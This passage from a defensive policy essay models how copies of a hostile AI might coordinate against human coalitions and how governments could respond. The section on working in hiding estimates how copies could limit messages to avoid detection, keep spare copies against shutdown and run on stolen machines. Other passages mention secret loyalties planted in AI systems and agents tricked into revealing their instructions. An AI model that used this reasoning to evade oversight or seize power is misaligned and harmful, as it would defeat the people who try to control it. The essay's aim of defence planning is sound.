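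Being identical can also be a handicap. In the example of two patrol crews and three piers, crews that choose independently can reach 62 per cent coverage only if they follow different rules. If two identical copies follow the same rule and cannot communicate, their best option is to pick piers at random, which covers each pier 56 per cent of the time. Numbering the copies in advance solves this problem, but somebody has to foresee that they will need different roles.

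### Will AIs learn to coordinate gradually?

The researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that AIs will eventually coordinate well, but expects this ability to grow gradually. People would then see AI power concentrating and could respond before the harm became extreme. Barnett also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans, which would leave the problem of flawless coordination to later, smarter decision-makers.

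Barnett also doubts that copies would unite automatically. Rival developers train different models, and each developer adjusts its models for different uses. Even exact copies might each care about their own survival or resources, as identical twins do. Barnett thinks coordination depends mainly on synchronising effort without waste, which reasoning the same way doesn't guarantee.

Critics replied that gradual improvement does not prevent AIs from eventually acting as one agent. People might also see the danger grow and still fail to respond, as they have with climate change. Another critic suggested that hostile AIs with a temporary advantage would have to use it quickly. Barnett answered that this assumes the hostile AIs are united, which is the point in dispute. Another reply, about the differences between models, was that a developer can send one update to millions of copies at once,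 which no human organisation can do with its staff.

In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo takes a position between these views. He expects developers to run many copies of any general AI, because each copy does useful work. The copies would need norms and structures for sharing information, just as people do, but they could redesign these structures far more easily than people can redesign their brains. Ngo thinks such a collective would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly than a single, equally intelligent AI, because its members may come to want different things. He adds that competition between members could make the whole group more dangerous.

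*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026) tested how far current models treat a copy's interests as their own. A model could choose to end its own operation to give its counterpart 10,000 extra credits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in fewer than half of the cases in most conditions, and only about half the time when the counterpart was its own continuation. Its cooperation with copies did not appear to be based on being able to predict what they would do. The result counts against the idea that copies automatically behave as one agent, but the credits were part of a game, so it doesn't show how copies would behave in a real conflict.

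### Hayek's argument for local decisions

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy efficiently, because the knowledge they need is local, scattered among many people, and often hard to put into words. The same objection might apply to a single plan for millions of AI copies. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that advanced AI weakens Hayek's case because it turns local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and lets one decision-maker process far more of that data.

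In their model, a headquarters oversees N local units but can process only K of them at a time. Joint direction makes each manager's investment λ times as productive, and α is the fraction of its original value that the investment keeps if the manager works alone. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

Suppose there are 100 units and α is 0.2. If the headquarters can process only 20 of them, the condition requires joint direction to make investment six times as productive. If it can process all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below these thresholds. The model is about giving managers a reason to invest, which copies with one goal would not need, so K, the number of units the headquarters can process, matters most for an attacker.

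Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also explain why an economy run entirely by AI might still leave some decisions to local systems. Signals take time to travel and connections fail, so a drone that must react within milliseconds can't wait for a distant controller. Nobody can plan for every situation, and machines that react to one another create new ones. Local decisions may also be better in turbulent periods. These reasons would all apply to an attacker whose opponents were disconnecting its machines and changing their defences. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still predict much more centralisation overall, but their argument is theoretical, and they support it with cases from retailing and other industries rather than observations of advanced AI.

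### Measurements of AI teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same total amount of computation as a single agent, so a team that used more of it on messages had less left for the task.

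Agents in "independent" teams worked separately, and a program combined their answers. Agents in "decentralised" teams debated with each other, and those in "centralised" teams took assignments from a coordinator that checked their results. Agents in "hybrid" teams had a coordinator and could also talk to each other. The table shows how many more tokens (the units of text that models read and write) each kind of team used than a single agent, and how its results differed from the single agent's.

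| Team | Additional tokens | Financial analysis | Planning in a Minecraft game | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | +57% | −70% | −15% |
| Decentralised | 263% | +75% | −42% | −5% |
| Centralised | 285% | +81% | −50% | −3% |
| Hybrid | 515% | +73% | −39% | −2% |

Across all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but results varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis divides well, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, but the planning tasks consist of steps that depend on each other. To craft one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

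Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that the single agent could already complete more than about 45 per cent of the time. The journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. A more capable attacker might therefore need fewer copies for each task and so avoid some coordination costs. It would still need many copies to attack many places at once.

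Checks by a coordinator limited the damage from mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs that coordination failures multiplied the work by about 17 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. The final results differed much less. An attacker that wanted the same protection would need a coordinator, which defenders could try to find and shut down.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that ran the same model, which is closer to the case of identical copies. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded if the researchers could merge the two versions and both features worked.

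Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in only 25 per cent of the 652 tasks, about half as often as one agent that built both features. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits but did not significantly increase the success rate. For example, two agents would agree on who should edit which lines, but not on what values the code should use.

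Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other proceeded as if that work didn't exist. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and the other 26 per cent involved unanswered questions or other communication failures. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 with three and 30 with four. These agents failed because each knew only part of the situation and made poor use of what the other told it. None of them had a reason to cheat its partner.

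### Newer models and better-organised teams

The gap between pairs and single agents has since narrowed. In a new run that CooperBench (2026) reported in May, pairs with a shared version-control system succeeded in 51 per cent of tasks and single agents in 56 per cent. Teams with a leader, a shared task list and a common notepad reached 61 per cent but were the slowest, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent. The set-up changed between the two reports, so the improvement isn't due to better models alone.

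Results from the second half of 2026 also favour organised teams. *AutoSwarm* (2026) tested a system that gives each agent a defined responsibility and reviews its work before others build on it. The system raised the success rate on long programming tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points with three different models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), each agent planned routes for its own robots while the other agents' routes stayed fixed, and received a correction that showed how its changes would affect the others. Teams of three found collision-free plans in every run, and their plans were better than those of a single agent that controlled all the robots. On a larger task, six agents searched about twice as fast as one, a third of the theoretical sixfold speedup.

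Developers have also begun to train models for this kind of work. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a model that learned to divide tasks, delegate them and change the plan when new results arrived. Until recently, programmers usually had to build such procedures around the model.

AI models are weaker at some cooperative skills than others. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of cooperative planning, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94 per cent of tasks that involved handing something over but only 57 per cent of those that involved deciding who should do what. *OmniGameArena* (2026) reported in June that the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.37 and 0.18 on two cooperative video games.

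Models also vary widely in how readily they coordinate without instructions. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) examined whether agents would coordinate through a shared store of information without being told to. GPT-6 Astra agents did so in all 50 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents in two of 50. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40 trials, so this tendency does not simply increase with capability.

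Larger teams still have more overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total tokens rose throughout. This is weak evidence that eight is the best size, because an agent that does nothing also lowers the average, and token counts don't measure the quality of the result. The experiment also used Kimi K2, an older model.

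The overhead of coordinating AI agents is falling quickly. Within five months, published CooperBench results went from pairs that did half as well as a single agent to organised teams that did better than one. This is compatible with Barnett's expectation of gradual improvement, but it leaves less time to respond than "gradual" might suggest. The gains depend mostly on assigned roles and shared records. None of the tests included an opponent, whereas a hostile AI would have to maintain those roles and records while people were trying to find it.

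### Copies that make different mistakes

Copies of a model can respond differently to the same situation because language models choose their words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this inconsistency. They asked models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini each question at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

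error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error the model makes consistently, and variance is the error that changes between attempts. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where the model always fails in the same way, to 1, where its failures follow no pattern.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, models were less coherent the longer they reasoned and the more actions they took. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent, and sometimes less, though this last trend was noisy. The results suggest that an AI failure may look more like an industrial accident than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

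Inconsistency makes it harder for an attacker's copies to predict one another, so they can't rely on reaching the same decision without communicating. But the attacker can reduce this inconsistency by combining several attempts, which Hägele and colleagues found lowers incoherence. For example, if an error of 1 consists of 0.4 bias and 0.6 variance, averaging ten independent attempts reduces the variance to 0.06 and the total error to 0.46. The bias remains because all the copies share it. Averaging also takes ten times the computing power and can't undo an action a copy has already taken.

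These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones can work for much longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 models on 77 long computer tasks, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 48 per cent. The paper concludes that models still have trouble sustaining productive work and turning partial solutions into finished ones. A campaign against a coalition of states would presumably take far longer than any of these tasks.

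### The cost of working in hiding

A company that runs a team of AI agents can give them fast connections, reliable machines and a complete record of each other's work, but a hostile AI might have none of these. Nobody has measured how much their absence would hinder it, so the figures below are only illustrations.

Messages between an AI attacker's copies could expose it, and sending fewer to stay hidden makes the attacker somewhat slower and less coordinated. Suppose ten copies each message every other copy once an hour, and each message has a one in 10,000 chance of leading defenders to them. They send 90 messages an hour, so after 10,000 messages, or less than five days, the chance that nobody has found them is 37 per cent. If they communicate only every five hours, it takes 23 days to reach the same risk, but what they know about each other may be five hours out of date.

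An AI attacker would also lose copies. If each copy has a 5 per cent chance per day of being shut down, a plan that needs ten particular copies for a day has only a 60 per cent chance of keeping all ten. With a spare for each, the chance that the plan can continue is about 98 per cent, but the attacker needs twice the computing power and must keep the spares up to date. The remaining copies may also be unable to tell whether a copy that stops responding has been shut down or is only out of contact.

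Defenders could study a captured copy of the AI, which may be a good guide to how all the other copies would react. A human prisoner is a much weaker guide to how every enemy soldier would react. Defenders might also make the captured copy send false messages to the others, so the attacker would face the Byzantine generals' problem too. Even without sabotage, copies may pass on false information, as the AI in the 2025 espionage campaign did.

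Computers are another constraint. Karnofsky acknowledges in Cold Takes that if most copies ran in a few places, people could greatly reduce the number of copies by attacking those places or shutting them down. He still thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself. But connections between scattered machines are slower and less reliable, and the most capable models run on specialised chips that ordinary office computers don't have. An attacker on stolen machines would also lose them whenever their owners repaired or replaced them. An AI whose copies ran legitimately throughout the economy would avoid much of this as long as nobody suspected it.

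Finally, copies may stop having the same goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that agents lose track of earlier decisions and quietly drift from the goals they were given. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) adds that when an agent condenses its records to make room for new ones, it can lose constraints without any sign of the loss. Copies working in different places would condense different records, and they may diverge further if they also learn by changing their own programs. *AGIs as collectives* points out that it is difficult to retrain a group whose members learned separately, because it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a joint result.

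If an attacker had 1,000 copies, and each had a 1 per cent chance per week of drifting far enough to work against the others, about 96 would have done so after ten weeks. The rest could no longer assume that every report was honest, so they would have to monitor one another, a cost that Dai expected shared values to remove. The attacker could regularly restart its copies from the original version, but each restarted copy would have to use records to recover what its predecessor had learned, and those records could contain the same errors.

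## Ways to cut the cost of coordination without merging the defenders

Human organisations that don't want to merge can also assign roles and keep shared records, both of which helped AI teams. Some remedies only require members to use the same vocabulary, while others let a partner or a machine act on a member's behalf. Giving up more authority usually saves more time, but a mistake by whoever holds that authority then does more damage.

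### Common terms and agreed thresholds

Common standards take the least authority from members. Since the early 2000s, security teams have marked information with the colours of the Traffic Light Protocol, which show how far a recipient may pass it on. Information marked red stays with the people who received it, while green may go to the wider community. The sender doesn't have to negotiate terms for each message. A common data format also saves work, because each of fifty organisations then needs one translation instead of as many as 49.

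Standards don't give anyone a reason to send a message. CISA's sharing service lost two thirds of its participants even though they could all use the same format.

Members can also agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials who played cabinets in RAND Europe's exercises put such thresholds among their priorities. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for an incident in which people can no longer adequately constrain a general-purpose AI. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of such incidents and on criteria for detecting them. They also want developers to write and practise escalation protocols and to prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. They say governments should consider requiring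 companies to report AI incidents and should protect employees who raise the alarm.

Most of these proposals would speed up detection and information sharing while leaving each institution in charge of its own response. They are recommendations that have not been tested in a real emergency. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

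A threshold is most useful when paired with a planned response, which may depend on the cause. One proposed scheme would respond to accidents with automatic shutdowns and human checkpoints. Against a hostile AI, the scheme would also cut off networks and computing power and, in the worst case, shut down critical infrastructure despite the harm to the public. Defenders who didn't yet know the cause would need measures that work in either case.

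Some governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A national plan can settle which ministry leads at home, but not what other countries will do. Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests that international organisations could prepare protocols they can start without waiting for states to agree. Its examples include the Financial Stability Board, which already has arrangements for coordinating during a financial crisis. The Board can bring regulators together quickly, but its decisions don't legally bind them.

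### Practising the plan

A plan saves little time if defenders first read it during an attack. Coalitions that practiced did much better in battle, and the Trachenberg Plan let each commander act without writing to the others. Rehearsal also exposes missing telephone numbers and legal obstacles while there is time to deal with them.

An exercise only helps if somebody then has the money and authority to fix the problems it reveals. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They identified many of the right problems, including that some residents had no way to leave the city. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later.

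In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which simulate AI crises, participants rehearse the decisions of only one government. A coalition would also need to rehearse the exchanges between governments and with the companies that own the affected systems, because these exchanges take longest when nobody has practiced them.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

Rivals can set up a way to communicate without becoming allies. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises had wanted something similar.

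A military hotline could shorten the time it takes to attribute an AI operation. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals appear in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), wants one through which a government could say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The other side might then hold back from treating it as a deliberate attack.

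The Cold War offers some support for this idea. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters, and the two sides set up a direct line the following year. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area. Nobody can know whether Soviet commanders would otherwise have misread the flight, but an AI channel should prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

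Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the new arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and may lower the risk of accidental escalation. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Washington said the accompanying dialogue concerned "super intelligence", while Beijing called it an AI dialogue.

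A government may also choose not to answer a hotline. Chinese officials refused their American counterparts' calls in February 2023, when a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have chosen a response, which may take days. A hotline delivers messages faster, but it doesn't shorten the time a government needs to decide what to say. The two governments could avoid some of that delay by authorising the officials on duty to share specified facts, such as which systems have failed, before anyone agrees on a political position.

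### Several commanders and one plan

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people in 13 days. Fire departments from different places had arrived with incompatible radios, different names for the same equipment and no agreement on who was in charge. In response, firefighters developed the Incident Command System. Donald Moynihan's study of the system, *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, describes their problem as a paradox. A crisis needs more skills than any one hierarchy has, which calls for a network of organisations, but it also needs the quick decisions that people associate with a hierarchy.

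The system gives everyone the same vocabulary and a standard set of roles, such as planning and logistics. Each supervisor directs only about three to seven people, and the organisation adds levels as the incident grows. Staff write an action plan for a fixed period, often 12 hours, and revise it for the next period.

In the Incident Command System, several agencies with legal responsibility for an incident can form a "unified command". Morey and other military researchers use this term for an arrangement with a single commander, but here each responsible agency supplies a commander, and the commanders work from the same post. They agree on one plan, and normally one operations chief carries it out. Each agency keeps its legal authority and remains accountable for its own people. This gives them *unity of effort*, meaning that separate organisations work towards the same objective without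 a common commander.

Agencies that share a command post and a plan pass information to each other with much less delay and don't give field teams conflicting orders. Each commander gives up the freedom to run a separate operation but can still refuse to approve the joint plan. If the commanders can't agree, no one in the arrangement has the authority to decide for them.

The evidence comes from case studies, not experiments. The response to the 11 September 2001 attack on the Pentagon is usually considered a success. Local firefighters led the response alongside the FBI and the military, and many of the people involved already knew each other from exercises. The system had also worked well enough in forest fires for the federal government to make it the preferred approach to all kinds of emergencies. Hurricane Katrina was the most serious setback. Moynihan concludes that responders didn't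 use the system successfully during it, though none of the official reviews rejected the basic approach.

Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the local agencies that would normally have formed the core of the response and destroyed much of their communications. The White House proposed that one officer command the federal troops and the state's National Guard, but Louisiana's governor refused, so the two forces worked in the same city under separate commanders. Some disaster researchers blame bad outcomes on too little central control, while others think a large response is a network that nobody can run as a hierarchy.

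An AI attack might resemble Hurricane Katrina more than a forest fire, because it could affect many places at once and disable the systems that responders use to talk to each other. Unlike a fire, it might also have no single site where commanders can meet, and the attacker could read their plans. A coalition could set up several regional posts that follow a common procedure, although the posts would then have to coordinate with each other. It could also keep printed plans and radios that don't depend on the networks under attack.

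### The task force in Iraq

Several organisations can also act quickly if the people closest to events know enough to decide for themselves. Armies call this *mission command*. A superior explains the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose how to achieve the aim.

The best-known recent example is the US special operations task force that fought al-Qaeda in Iraq, which its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, describes in *Team of Teams*. When he took over in 2003, it had some of the best-trained units in the US armed forces, but they worked poorly with each other and with the intelligence agencies. A team that raided a house might send the captured documents and computers to another unit in a bag, and the people named in them had often moved by the time an analyst looked.

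McChrystal gave people more information before he changed who made decisions. He put staff from different units and agencies in one large operations room and held a video briefing of up to two hours, six days a week. Thousands of people eventually joined it, including members of the CIA and FBI and staff at embassies. Units lent members to one another for months at a time. He also told commanders to send talented people as liaison officers, reasoning that if a unit didn't miss the person it sent, it had chosen the wrong one.

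Subordinates had been waking him at night to approve strikes, and he realised he rarely knew anything they didn't. He then let lower-ranking officers make more of these decisions, while the daily briefing kept him informed. He had expected to trade quality for speed, but he reports that the decisions also got better.

McChrystal says the task force went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006 with only slightly more people and money. Most of the time saved was between raids, because information from one could lead to the next within the same night.

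But the number of raids doesn't measure their success. A raid on the wrong house counts as much as one that captures a bomb-maker, and it may create new enemies. Iraq Body Count, which tallies reported civilian deaths, recorded about two and a half times as many in 2006 as in 2004. This doesn't show that the raids failed, since violence might have been worse without them. Violence fell sharply from late 2007, but by then the United States had sent more troops, many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda and the largest Shia militia had declared a ceasefire. The task force also gained more surveillance aircraft during those years. The main account of its work comes from the man who ran it.

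The case is therefore decent evidence that shared information and delegation can speed up a group of agencies, but weak evidence about whether the agencies win. They were also easier to coordinate than a coalition of states would be. The CIA and FBI kept their own chains of command, but everyone worked for the same government, and the military units answered to McChrystal.

Wide sharing also increases the risk of leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents from a network shared by many agencies, including about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. The State Department responded by cutting that network off from its cable database. A hostile AI that compromised one participant's account could have watched every briefing. Members might reduce this risk by sharing signs of an attack widely but telling only a few people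 how they plan to respond.

### Permission granted before the crisis

*Pre-delegated authority* is permission granted before a crisis to take specified actions when specified conditions are met. For example, a coalition might let any member block traffic from a compromised data centre if two separate sensors detect an attack there. The members still argue about whether to allow this, but they do so months earlier, so authorisation adds almost nothing to the decision time during an attack. But they give up their veto in the cases the agreement covers.

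Drexler argues generally for such permissions in section 27 of his report. Competition will push people to let machines make tactical decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile, because a human would be too slow. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less clear criteria, and there is usually more time to make them. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can use its ability and still make the choice. A strategy chosen slowly can include very fast responses. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades but which provides for an immediate counterstrike.

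Drexler expects few unforeseen events to require a completely new strategy at superhuman speed, particularly if decision-makers have had excellent AI advice. A leader short of time could choose quickly from a menu of good options, and an approved strategy could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. But the more flexibility it allows, the more of the real decisions the automated systems make.

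The argument is conceptual, and it is more convincing for one government than for a coalition. A president can commit one country by scanning a menu and choosing by instinct, but ten leaders scanning the same menu may make ten different choices. The coalition could instead agree on a default that applies unless a majority objects within an hour. A hostile AI is also more likely than most opponents to look for a situation the strategy doesn't cover.

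Stock exchanges already use pre-delegated authority across institutions. If the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent in a day, all American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes without having to confer first. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading halted, which made the halt come sooner. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it. People who know about a trigger may act in ways that set it off, and an attacker could do so deliberately.

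A faulty response can also spread as fast as a good one. Many companies let CrowdStrike update its security software on their computers without asking, because waiting for each owner's approval would delay protection against new attacks. On 19 July 2024 the firm sent out a defective update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and airlines and hospitals took days to recover.

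An automatic response can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. Suppose an attack does 10 units of damage an hour, and a needless disconnection does 2. If five bodies take an average of 27.4 hours to agree on a response, disconnecting at once prevents 274 units of damage in a real attack. A needless disconnection that lasts until all five have reviewed it does about 55 units of damage. Acting at once is then better on average if more than one alarm in six is real.

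The members can limit the harm from false alarms by making a disconnection expire. If it ends after six hours unless one of the other four bodies renews it, a false alarm does only 12 units of harm, as long as nobody renews it by mistake. With the same average review time of 12 hours, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of the four reviews a real attack before the disconnection ends. Acting at once is then worthwhile even if only about one alarm in twenty is real. The numbers are invented, but reversible actions that expire seem to be the best candidates for pre-delegation.

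Actions that affect another country need tighter limits. Jiang warns that one side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake this for an attack and retaliate. AsiaOne reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. A coalition could act on both concerns by letting machines isolate its members' own networks but requiring people to approve any action that affects someone else's.

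### AI tools for reaching agreement

AI could also shorten the negotiations. In 2026, a group of AI researchers sketched several tools for doing so, which differ in how much authority members would have to delegate.

In *fast facilitation*, an AI system interviews between three and 300 people separately, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes a next step. Participants accept the proposal or explain what is wrong with it, and the system revises it. The group doesn't have to find a time when everyone can meet. The designers consider this fairly feasible with existing technology, as long as the system can resist participants who lie or try to manipulate it.

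*Automated negotiation* gives each party an AI delegate that learns what the party wants. The delegates bargain through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive confidential information from each without passing it to the others. They then bring back a proposal for people to accept or reject. This could reduce the time governments spend bargaining, but not their temptation to exaggerate. The designers accept that no mediator can always make honesty each party's best strategy without giving up many good deals. They also think that today's systems aren't secure enough for high-stakes talks.

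With *automated arbitration*, parties agree in advance that a neutral AI will settle certain disputes. The AI gathers the records, considers the case from several points of view and explains its ruling, which can be appealed to a human. A coalition has no common superior to settle disputes between its members, so the AI could fill that role, for example by deciding who pays for a shared repair. But members have to accept rulings they dislike, and so far nobody can prove that the AI is neutral.

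*Confidential monitoring* lets one organisation check facts about another without seeing its secret data. The two organisations jointly appoint an AI auditor and agree on the questions it may answer. The auditor examines one side's data and reports its conclusions to both, and the operator then deletes the data. For example, China could check whether an American company had shut down a dangerous model without seeing the company's code. The designers consider this one of the hardest tools to build, because the inspected side might show the auditor false records and both sides would have to trust the machine the auditor runs on.

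Trials so far have involved volunteers and low stakes. The designers cite Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which wrote group statements for British participants who disagreed on political questions. In the 2024 study of more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. In a competition run by researchers at MIT, AI agents carried out more than 180,000 negotiations using instructions written by human contestants. Warm agents did better than average, but some contestants succeeded by tricking the opposing agent into revealing its instructions or limits, which a hostile AI would presumably also try.

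These tools also leave the approval rule unchanged. If AI cut the average review in the five-body example from 12 hours to six, unanimous approval would take 13.7 hours instead of 27.4. If only three approvals were required, approval would take 9.4 hours even without AI. Better tools therefore help most when members also change what they have to agree on.

The designers acknowledge that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the public, and that a small group could use them to plan a coup. Rich organisations may get the tools first, and diplomats may be late to adopt them, even though the tools might matter most in diplomacy. The designers still expect the benefits to outweigh the harms, but only for carefully chosen versions of the tools.

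A reader raised an objection that matters more for defence against a hostile AI. If AI delegates negotiate throughout the economy, a misaligned AI has many more systems to influence, and it may find simple, obedient AIs easier to win over than people. The reader added that society could become more vulnerable even if they are no easier to win over, much as online banking gave thieves new ways to steal. The objection is speculative but plausible, and the tricks used in the competition show one way a misaligned AI might influence delegates. A coalition could let AI delegates draft agreements but allow only people to accept them, and require those people to confirm important commitments through a separate channel. These checks would take up some of the time that delegation saves.

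### What division protects

Some coordination overhead comes from arrangements a coalition may want to keep, such as having separate agencies. Separate agencies can correct each other's mistakes, as Sah and Stiglitz's models show, if they use different evidence and remain free to disagree.

Division also makes it harder for an attacker to capture the whole defence at once. Suppose a single command has a 5 per cent chance of being under the attacker's control. If five commands each face that risk independently, and any major action needs the approval of three, the attacker's chance of being able to order one falls to about 1 in 860. But the chance that it controls at least one of the five is 23 per cent, so a divided defence is worse at keeping secrets. If all five rely on the same compromised AI model, the protection disappears.

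The third thing at stake is political. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need their cooperation. Someone inside an AI project could also give systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might then build into their successors. Or a few people could keep the AIs that are best at planning, persuasion and hacking for themselves.

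A strong central defence against a hostile AI could put what a coup requires in one place. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening, so controlling part of an army may be enough. Davidson and colleagues add that if officers depended on one AI system for strategic advice, whoever controlled it could have every copy simultaneously recommend supporting a coup. A misaligned AI might also help a leader seize power and later take it for itself.

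Their remedies deliberately preserve some division of control. No one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should buy AI from several independent suppliers. Using several companies is not enough if they all rely on models from the same AI project, because a single hidden loyalty could then affect all their systems. Orders to military systems should pass through several officials or need approval from more than one senior officer, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

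This argument concerns possible future systems much more capable than those of 2025, and no one has tested it directly. It also conflicts with the need for speed, since each additional approval slows the response. The conflict is smaller for defensive measures, because an officer who can disconnect the army's own servers for six hours gains little power, while one who can send armed robots into a city gains a great deal. Members can therefore delegate defensive measures like disconnecting servers widely and still require several approvals for actions like deploying armed robots.

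### The case for one command or one guardian

Morey's data on past wars are good evidence for a single command, since coalitions under one commander had the best estimated chance of winning. A single authority can also move money to its weakest member, choose one response and take account of harm that separate owners ignore. None of the milder remedies can do all of this. If a hostile AI needed only hours to gain a decisive advantage, a unified command post would be too slow, and pre-delegated permissions would cover only the attacks that someone had foreseen.

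Leventov's proposed guardian AI is meant for that situation and would be more adaptable than a defence made of automated rules. Davidson and colleagues themselves allow for a centralised AI project if it is necessary to reduce other risks, though they want strong protections against a coup.

Members could try to limit a central authority by time and purpose. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for centuries they gave up power when their task was done. The limit worked as long as others had the strength to enforce it. In 44 BC the Senate made Julius Caesar, whose legions had won a civil war, dictator for life. Such limits might fail from the first day with a guardian AI powerful enough to defeat any hostile AI, because no one else could make it step down.

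The members would also have to agree to build it, and rival states would want proof that it wasn't secretly loyal to the country that trained it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams searched an AI model for a hidden objective. Teams that could study the model's training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model from outside did not. A convincing inspection would therefore probably require the developer to show rival governments its training data and, ideally, its code.

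## When delay and division are enough to lose

Many coalitions have wasted time and effort and still won, so overhead alone doesn't determine the outcome. Simple models can show how much delay and division defenders can withstand and still win. Most of the figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast a hostile AI's attack on a coalition would grow.

### An attack that keeps doubling

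Suppose an attack doubles in size every d hours, and defenders can still contain it when it is C times as large as it was at detection. Their response then has to take effect within

d × log₂(C) hours.

If d is 6 and C is 1,000, they have about 60 hours, because ten doublings multiply the attack by 1,024. Doubling C, for instance by training twice as many people to clean infected machines, gives them time for only one more doubling, or 6 hours. Detecting the attack at half the size has the same effect. But slowing the attack so that it doubles every 12 hours gives them about 120 hours in total. To get 120 hours through capacity alone, they would have to be able to contain an attack a million times its original size.

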